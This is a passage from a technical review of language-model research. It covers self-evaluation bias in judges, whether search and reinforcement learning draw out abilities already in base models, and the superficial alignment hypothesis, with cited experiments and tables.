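Their theory covers only independent samples of complete responses. They suggest that methods which repeatedly steer text towards high scores, such as tree search, could amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they did not test this.

### Is self-evaluation safer?

Self-evaluation avoids the errors of an outside reward model, but a model that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake when it writes an answer and when it judges one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the study found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At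 those odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also finds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that using a judge from another model family often helps more than self-evaluation. Stronger models tended to be better judges of other families' answers but worse judges of their own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that, for most models, skill at answering questions correlated only weakly with skill at judging answers.

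Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a search that relies on such judgments. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them without running them. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the share of selected programs that the model approved rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The model's approval rate therefore overstated the pass rate by about 59 percentage points with 16 candidates, compared with about 20 points with one.

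Quality stayed flat here instead of falling, perhaps because the model answered only yes or no. More samples would help the search pick out the most overrated program if the scores were finely graded, but not once several programs are tied at yes.

The problem remained with an outside judge. When the larger Qwen3-8B chose among the same programs, its approval rate was still 38 percentage points above the true pass rate. Zhou also had Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judge the wrong programs, and they unanimously accepted 16% of them, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Requiring several judges to agree therefore helps less than you would predict from their individual error rates.

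When the judge had to write its own solution before considering the candidate, Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 38 points to 23. But Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The technique helps only if the judge can often solve the problem, and it is harder to apply to open-ended requests, which have no single answer to compare against.

A model's judgments can still be useful when it shares errors with the model it judges. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. A model acting as judge predicted which queries were correct better than agreement among repeated samples did. This held for judges from two providers. The advantage shrank when GPT-4o-mini judged queries from the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

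Most of this evidence concerns correctness, and all of Zhou's models had been post-trained. The closest evidence on base models judging harm comes from Li and colleagues, who found that choosing among 500 samples by self-evaluation helped LLaMA 30B but not LLaMA 7B. Because this comparison used only one sample size, it cannot show whether a smaller search would have done better.

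## Do search results show that the ability was already in the base model?

If a search gets a correct proof out of a frozen base model, then the model could already write that proof. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any model can in principle produce any text. Even an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a given 100-token proof about once in $10^{500}$ attempts.

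### How much a selection can add

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the base model generates all $n$ samples, and the scorer only picks one. That choice carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For 500 samples, that is about 9 bits.

Choosing one sample out of 500 provides about nine bits of information, which is too little to specify a long solution. Suppose a solution depends on 200 choices between two options, and only one option works each time. A model that chose at random would need about $2^{200}$ samples to get them all right. For one sample in 500 to succeed, the model must choose correctly about 97% of the time, so nearly all of the solution comes from its weights.

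But nine bits are almost enough to specify an answer on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing these numbers at random would find the right one within 256 guesses 23% of the time, and within 1,024 guesses 64% of the time. If the scorer is an answer key, we may learn little about the model from a success after that many samples.

The bits also add up when a program selects repeatedly. Choosing among ten candidates for every token, as ARGS does, can add 3.3 bits per token, or 332 bits over 100 tokens. At that rate, the scorer could determine much of the text.

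For "the ability was already there" to mean much, the base model should produce good responses far more often than guessing would, and a modest search should be able to find them with a scorer that doesn't supply the answer. How many samples count as modest depends on the use, since 500 may be reasonable for an open research problem but far too many for a chat reply. A set of tests for a long program is a fairly good scorer because a pass or fail result gives little information about how to write the program. An answer key for three-digit numbers is a poor scorer because it supplies the answer.

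### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Much of the evidence comes from comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During this training, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after such training. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the AIME.

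The trained versions led at $k = 1$. As $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Longer training widened the gap. This table shows one run from Qwen2.5-7B, tested on competition problems that the researchers kept out of training.

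| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning achieves, but their results are a little less uniform. When they compared six training algorithms, three finished very slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on these problems, and all six did on MATH500, where the base model already solved 96.2%. A safer conclusion is that this training multiplied single-attempt accuracy and left the set of solvable problems about the same or somewhat smaller.

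They also checked whether the base model would plausibly write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model gave those solutions about as high a probability per token as it gave its own most predictable ones. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that training made solutions the base model could already write more common.

The same overtaking occurred in programming and in problems with images. However, those comparisons started from models that had already been through post-training, so they show what reinforcement learning adds to an instruction-tuned model and provide less evidence about pretraining.

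### Right answers from wrong reasoning

To see how often right answers came from wrong reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after the researchers removed problems with easily guessed answers, the base model had at least one for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model did for four of six.

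In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 8 billion weights to check the reasoning in far more solutions. They counted a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. Under this rule, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning, stayed clearly ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 samples. The base model eventually caught up when only the answers had to be correct.

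This is a serious objection to using pass@k on the AIME, and the arithmetic of random guessing supports it, but it does not apply to every benchmark. On MATH500 the stricter count made little difference, because the base model quickly found sound solutions, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The judge may also have made mistakes that favoured the trained model's tidier solutions, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times per solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

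### Training that reaches new problems

Standard reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that the base model never solves. GRPO, the usual algorithm, generates a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the rewards produce no update to the weights. Yue and colleagues' results are roughly what one would expect from a method that can only strengthen successes it has already sampled.

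Other ways of training avoid this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, but complete solutions stayed below 1%. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

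Based on the settings that Sun and colleagues describe, those 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts. Training is also a search, but it updates the weights along the way, so later attempts start from a better model, unlike in a one-off selection among 500 samples. The starting model here had already had post-training, and the algorithm used partial credit to distinguish failures that were closer to success, so the result does not show what a base model would do with pass-or-fail rewards alone. It does show that failure in 128 attempts need not be permanent. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a related success on graph-search problems, in which a model learned to solve a version it originally could not after researchers mixed easier versions into the training.

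*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used solutions from a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the teacher's solutions added outside knowledge. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

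### The strongest evidence from 2026

Mathematics tests favor base models, because their pretraining text contains so much mathematics. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, from four families, on tasks that require several steps of tool use, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated online shop. These environments check the actions along the way, which makes lucky successes less likely. The base models got a simple prompt and a program that tolerated badly formatted tool calls.

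The post-trained models usually did better with one attempt, but in most settings the base models overtook them within 128 attempts. For Gemma-4-31B in the online shop, this took about three. Gemma-4-31B's results over 128 attempts at each task were as follows:

| Outcome | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
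| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks but left it unable to do many that the base model could sometimes do. Three attempts is a small search, so success here is much better evidence of a usable ability than a success at $k = 1{,}024$. Some of that success came from the helper program, which raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49% on one of the three benchmarks. Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for the main comparison, which probably held back the models that had learned to rely on it.

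Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that pass@1024 mostly fell on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training mixture reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

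They also sorted solutions by strategy, using 16 samples per question from each model on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 samples for the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

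Sixteen samples are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them. A higher pass@1024 after training does not prove that a strategy is new either. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of finding one in 1,024 samples goes from 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already produce it. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that making existing strategies more or less common can by itself raise or lower pass@k. For someone with a limited budget, the difference between a new ability and a very rare one may not matter much.

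### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Inserting the trained model's token choices into the base model's text is a more direct way to find out what training adds. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token choices of four pairs of models on MATH problems. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at only about 1% to 4% of positions, and it was almost always among the base model's top five. Replacing the base model's token at those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match is guaranteed almost by construction, because the experiment always took the most likely token, so replacing every disagreement produces the trained model's own text. The small number of disagreements is the more informative result.

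Zhang and colleagues ran a test without this problem. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each step, a program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the program used the trained model's token. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. They also tried forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and then letting it write the rest without intervention. They drew 16 responses per problem.

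| Who chose the tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model after a forced "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement in pass@1. Power sampling, by comparison, gave no consistent gain on such problems.

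One problem, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation within certain limits, shows how a single token can matter. The base model can split the solutions into two groups, but in 16 attempts it never got the right total. One of the combined responses counts 51 pairs in one group and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. At that point the base model's most likely token would have started a new section, but the trained model supplied "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap between the groups, which found one pair in both and corrected the total to 117.

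So the base model could do the check, which supports the view that the ability was there. With 256 samples per problem, it also solved as many of the 120 problems as the trained model, 61.6% compared with 61.4%. (These are AIME answers, so some of the base model's successes may be lucky.)

However, the base model would not have made those choices itself. Whenever the program borrowed a token, the base model ranked another token higher, so it gave the borrowed one a probability of at most one half. Each replacement therefore added at least one bit, and a response contained about 250 replacements. Best-of-500 adds at most nine bits, so no feasible search of that kind could reproduce all of the choices. Many of them probably don't matter, though. In the successful responses that the researchers examined most closely, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as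 "maybe" for "perhaps".

A simple rule could not supply the useful choices either. When a program forced "Wait" wherever the base model began a new section after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty could be used to predict where the two models' probabilities differed most, but not which token to use there. At least in this pair of models, much of what training added was judgment about when to use skills the base model already had.

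The combination solved 67.5% of problems within 256 samples, which is more than the trained model solved, though its lead over the base model could be chance. This suggests that the better choices a model learns in training don't have to come with a loss of variety. The method runs both models at every step, so it can be used to study training but not to replace it.

### What a forced opening can do

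A forced first word carries far less information than 250 borrowed tokens, and it cannot contain the answer to any particular problem. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for the best two-token opening. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write and, without using an answer key, picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed with each other most often. They made this choice once for all problems, and it supplies at most 4.3 bits of information.

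The best opening found for Olmo-3-7B, a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, beginning with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Longer responses alone do not explain these gains, since some other openings led to responses twice as long but worse results than no forced opening.

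This comes closest to showing that the ability was already present in the useful sense, because the gain is large, the search is tiny, and the scorer has no access to the answers. Reinforcement learning also made the same openings more common, from 14% to 65% for the Olmo model and from 4% to 58% for the Qwen model. "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' test, probably because AIME problems require more good decisions after the opening and because their trained model was a stronger comparison.

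The openings work because of the models' pretraining data. In the late stage of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the late stage from the same starting point. Beginning a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. Some of what a search finds in a recent base model may therefore come from worked reasoning that its developers put into pretraining, and might once have saved for post-training, rather than from ordinary web text.

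### Larger models and longer training

All of these experiments used open models, the largest with about 35 billion weights. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), one of the few studies to examine a model's internals throughout reinforcement learning, tested only OLMo-2-1B on school arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same at all 13 stages, and the only detectable change was mostly at the final answer. Such a small model may have had little to learn from such easy problems except how to finish its solutions.

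The trends are hard to extend to the most capable models. In the Gemma-4 family, larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions, which suggests that larger models have more abilities available before post-training. But leading developers generally do not release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. Longer training could also change the result in either direction. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling for 450 steps, while Sun and colleagues' model scored near zero for about as long before it suddenly learned to solve the puzzles.

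## How much of a chat model's behaviour is already available in its base model?

Forcing two tokens can recover much of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model's performance in mathematics. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar idea about chat models in general, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (the paper's word for post-training) then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

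If much of a chat model's behaviour is already available in its base model, a small set of examples should turn the base model into an assistant. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chat models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had only 13 examples of handling harmful requests, and it responded safely to just six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

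The weak reading of the hypothesis is that post-training selects a tone and format the base model could already produce, and the strong reading is that it does nothing else. LIMA mainly supports the weak reading. A thousand examples cannot add much knowledge, so most of the model's knowledge must have come from pretraining. But this does not show that a million examples would add nothing more.

The hypothesis appeals to people who work on search because, if the base model already gives good responses, an outside program should be able to select them without changing the model's weights. However, "selection" can describe almost any post-training. By the formula behind guided decoding, any tuned model is equivalent to its base model steered by some reward, provided both models can produce the same texts. That reward might be a simple preference for politeness, or it might be detailed enough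 to encode a new skill. The hypothesis is therefore informative only if it limits how much the selection has to add.

### Which tokens change

Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had the tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only about 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three.

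Many of those tokens were words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry", which set a tone, organise the response or begin a refusal. In one response about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The two models differed most at the beginning of a response and less as it went on.

This is good evidence that the base model contained the facts, but weaker evidence that it could have written the response, because the comparison always gave it the tuned model's text to continue. By the time it predicted "Chihuahua", the tuned model had already begun answering the question.

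A small share of tokens can still require a lot of selection. In a 200-token response, 8% is 16 tokens, each with a probability of at most one quarter under the base model. Choosing all 16 takes at least 32 bits of selection, and best-of-n would need over four billion samples to match that. Fewer samples might be enough if other token choices make an equally good response.

Some of these tokens also affect more than style. "Sorry" can determine whether a model complies with a request, just as "Wait" changed the final answer in the earlier experiment on mathematical reasoning.

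### Three examples instead of training

If tuned models differ mainly in how they begin and organise a response, a prompt might supply the difference. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had already tried this. It retrieved about nine relevant examples for each request and got a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 base model to follow chat instructions. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses the same three examples every time, along with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The example answers engage with the question, list points in detail and end with a summary. One answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money. It sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

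Lin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 requests. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a lot. With plainly written example answers, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. The largest improvement was in safety, where URIAL raised Llama-2-70B from 1.50 to 4.96. But GPT-4 averaged 4.80 on this test, which left little room to tell good models apart.

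In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a clearer gap between base and tuned models on MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. They tested nine base models, including GPT-4's. URIAL beat the official tuned version on the first question for only two of them, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested.

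| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Some of the gap on follow-up questions came from the prompt, whose examples all stopped after one answer. Using two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as high as 6.71, still about a point below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples of any kind soon stopped helping, and first-question scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

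Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings, greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question. URIAL raised this only to 7.00, while the tuned version scored 8.06. Avoiding improbable tokens evidently helps a base model chat, just as it accounted for most of the benefit of power sampling in mathematics.

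The examples did more than the written rules, which made no clear difference in Zhao and colleagues' tests. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found the examples crucial. A base model partly picks up style from them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL's three examples and 6.83 with only the answers from those examples. But when Zhao and colleagues paired each question with the answer to another, the score fell to 5.69, below the 6.25 it got with no examples. The model apparently also picked up how the answers related to the questions.

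The most direct comparison between prompting and training gave both methods the same examples. On first questions, Mistral-7B did about equally well with either method up to 50 examples, and better with training beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when there were between 3 and 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 or more to match it. On follow-up questions, training was better for both models, and prompting with many examples made them worse than using none. None of the examples contained a follow-up question, so the trained models had generalised in a way that the prompted ones had not. This is a problem for the strong reading, at least if it means that a prompt can fully substitute for changing the weights.

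### Borrowing words from a small chat model

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small chat model to supply single words where a much larger base model is uncertain. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The chat model also determines when the response ends.

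This works because base models tend to be uncertain where tuned models would choose a different token. On grade-school word problems, when Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, its chat version had a different top token over 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would select only 11% of all positions, but these would include more than 80% of those where the chat version's choice was outside the base model's top three.

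In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many do not. Llama-2-70B immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the small model adds "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", and the base model works through the steps to reach 17.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy.

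| Family (large and small model) | Large base model | Small chat model | Nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The base models' low scores do not mean they lacked the knowledge. Gemma-2-27B got only 7.6% on a coin-flip task with two possible answers, far below chance, so it must often have failed to answer at all. In the most striking case, a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they reached 86.0%, slightly above the large chat model's 82.0%.

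Gemma's result on the grade-school problems supports the hypothesis less well. The small chat model scored 63.8%, nudging scored 74.6% and the large chat model scored 85.4%. Nudging closed only half of the gap between the two chat models, even though the base model had the same number of weights as the large chat model. Either post-training improved the large model's ability to solve these problems, or the small model's words were poor substitutes for the large model's own.

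### Why a few words go a long way

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measures how much a response narrows as the model writes it. The branching factor is

$$B = e^{\bar H},$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. A model that chose evenly among three tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 3. Post-training typically divides the branching factor by between two and five, but its effect at the start of a response can be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those rates lasted for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely openings, and the tuned model two or three.

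When Yang began a base model's response with a few words in the style of a tuned model, the branching factor quickly fell. Yang concludes that post-training mostly steers generation towards narrow paths already present in the base model. The experiment shows that a base model can become much more predictable without new weights, but predictable text is not necessarily good. A model stuck repeating one sentence would have a branching factor close to 1. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, even without those opening words. Replacing the model's own text with random tokens makes the branching factor jump before it falls again.

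Nudging can also lead a base model to wrong answers. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested it on six benchmarks with pairings drawn from nine models. Some pairs did much better than the base model alone, while others did much worse. When a Qwen model guided another Qwen model, the result was worse on every benchmark. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens generally did badly.

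Gan and colleagues' explanation is that the guide may be no more able than the base model to continue correctly at a difficult point. If the guide writes a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, the base model continues from that mistake and becomes uncertain again, which triggers more guidance. Capping the guide's share at 15% made the difficult pairs perform even worse, which suggests that frequent intervention is a result of bad guidance and not the main cause of failure.

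Their remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities instead of always taking the guide's word. The guide's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{p_g}{p_b + p_g} + 0.1\,P_b(t_g),$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $p_b$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the base model and the guide give to their own top tokens, and $P_b(t_g)$ is the probability the base model gives to the guide's top token. Suppose the base model gives a minus sign 0.35 and a plus sign 0.10, while the guide gives them 0.30 and 0.40. Nudging would insert the plus sign. With blending, the guide's weight is 0.54, and the minus sign wins by 0.32 to 0.26. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% on difficult pairs. The weight depends on confidence, however, so a guide that is confidently wrong will still get its way.

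### Why a prompt is not a search

A prompt changes which responses are likely, while a search picks among the responses that come up. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) offers a theory of how examples do this. In simplified form, a base model has learned many kinds of document, and the prompt is evidence about which kind $k$ it is continuing:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k p(y \mid \text{prompt}, k)\; p(k \mid \text{prompt}).$$

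The paper proves that with enough examples, the model's predictions become optimal for the kind of document the examples came from, if that kind is distinct enough from the others.

Suppose a question has a 2% chance of coming from a transcript of a helpful assistant and a 98% chance of coming from an ordinary web page. Suppose also that 60% of replies are good in such transcripts and 0.5% are good on web pages. The base model then gives a good reply 1.7% of the time. Now add three examples to the prompt, each ten times as likely to appear in an assistant transcript as on a web page. The chance that the document is a transcript rises to 95%, and the chance of a good reply rises to 57%. Without the examples, best-of-n would need 50 samples and a perfect scorer to match that.

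But 43% of the prompted replies are still bad, and drawing more samples helps only if a scorer can identify the bad ones. Prompting and sampling therefore work well together. Four samples with the prompt include a good reply 97% of the time, but without the prompt it takes about 200 samples to reach that rate.

*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) combines in-context examples with best-of-n sampling to get around low coverage. For each request, the program retrieves relevant examples with high rewards, has the model rewrite them in a suitable style, and puts them in the prompt before drawing samples. On safety and mathematics benchmarks, this gave better results for the same number of samples, or similar results with fewer.

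Prompting complicates the question of what was already in the base model, because the prompt adds information. URIAL's 1,011-token prompt can carry far more information than the nine bits in a choice among 500 samples. But the prompt is the same for every request, so it cannot contain the answers to particular questions. Examples retrieved for each request might contain part of the answer, so success with them is weaker evidence about the base model.

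### Measuring how much has to be added

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the hypothesis into a question about the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length of } P : P \text{ scores at least } \delta \text{ using } \theta\}.$$

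The program $P$ can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it.

Some of these limits are very low. The base model Olmo3-32B solved less than 30% of grade-school word problems without help, but 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. A similarly short program raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. The best of the shortest programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones trained the model on a few examples, and the best of the longest changed its weights.

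Other limits are very high. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score on the word problems, 58.4%. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so the program was long enough to replace every weight. After its developers' post-training, the best score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Some of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for the same benchmark.

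This measure also distinguishes methods that seem similar because they all leave the base model frozen. Power sampling adds a few lines of code. Nudging with Llama-2-7B-chat adds a second model of about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and guided decoding adds a reward model that may be just as large. Good results from nudging show that the small model's words were enough, but they don't show that the base model needed little outside information.

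Earlier critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more post-training, which should not happen if the model already has the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a short program can adapt the model well enough to reach a good score, while a better score requires a much longer program. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its final layer, and found that these gains were not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other programs are shorter and more accurate.

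Their definition keeps the hypothesis defensible by making it a matter of degree. The strong reading does not fit the evidence, because post-training took SmolLM3 well beyond anything the researchers could get from its base version, and Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve puzzles it had never solved before. The weak reading holds up better, although "tone and format" is too narrow a description of words that determine whether a model refuses, reasons step by step or checks its work. For many tasks, a base model already has most of what a good response requires, and a short prompt can bring out much of it. Further gains can require a much longer program. Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took one about 275 times as long.

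## Does a base model have preferences of its own?

A base model may be able to write and even recognise good responses without favouring them. When researchers say that a search brings out a model's "latent preferences", they can mean any of three things.

| Meaning | What the base model does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Produces some kinds of response more often than others | Frequencies in ordinary samples, over many prompts |
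| Recognition | Can tell which response people would prefer | Judgments that match people's more often than guessing would |
| Stable preference | Favours some outcomes consistently | Choices that survive changes in wording, option order and speaker |

A search with an outside scorer can succeed even if the base model has no tendency to give good responses, no ability to recognize them and no stable preference for them. Best-of-n sampling can find a kind of response that the model gives only 2% of the time, so its success shows that the model can produce such responses. Self-evaluation does require the model to recognize good responses, and RAIN worked best on models whose judgments of harm usually agreed with GPT-4's. Power sampling strengthens an existing tendency, but it favors the most probable individual texts, which may not be of the most common kind. None of these searches tests for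 a stable preference, because a person chose what to search for.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested recognition with a search for labels instead of responses. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and marks each one true or false without using human labels. It looks for labels that the base model can predict from one another. For statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

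$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other statements and labels}) - I,$$

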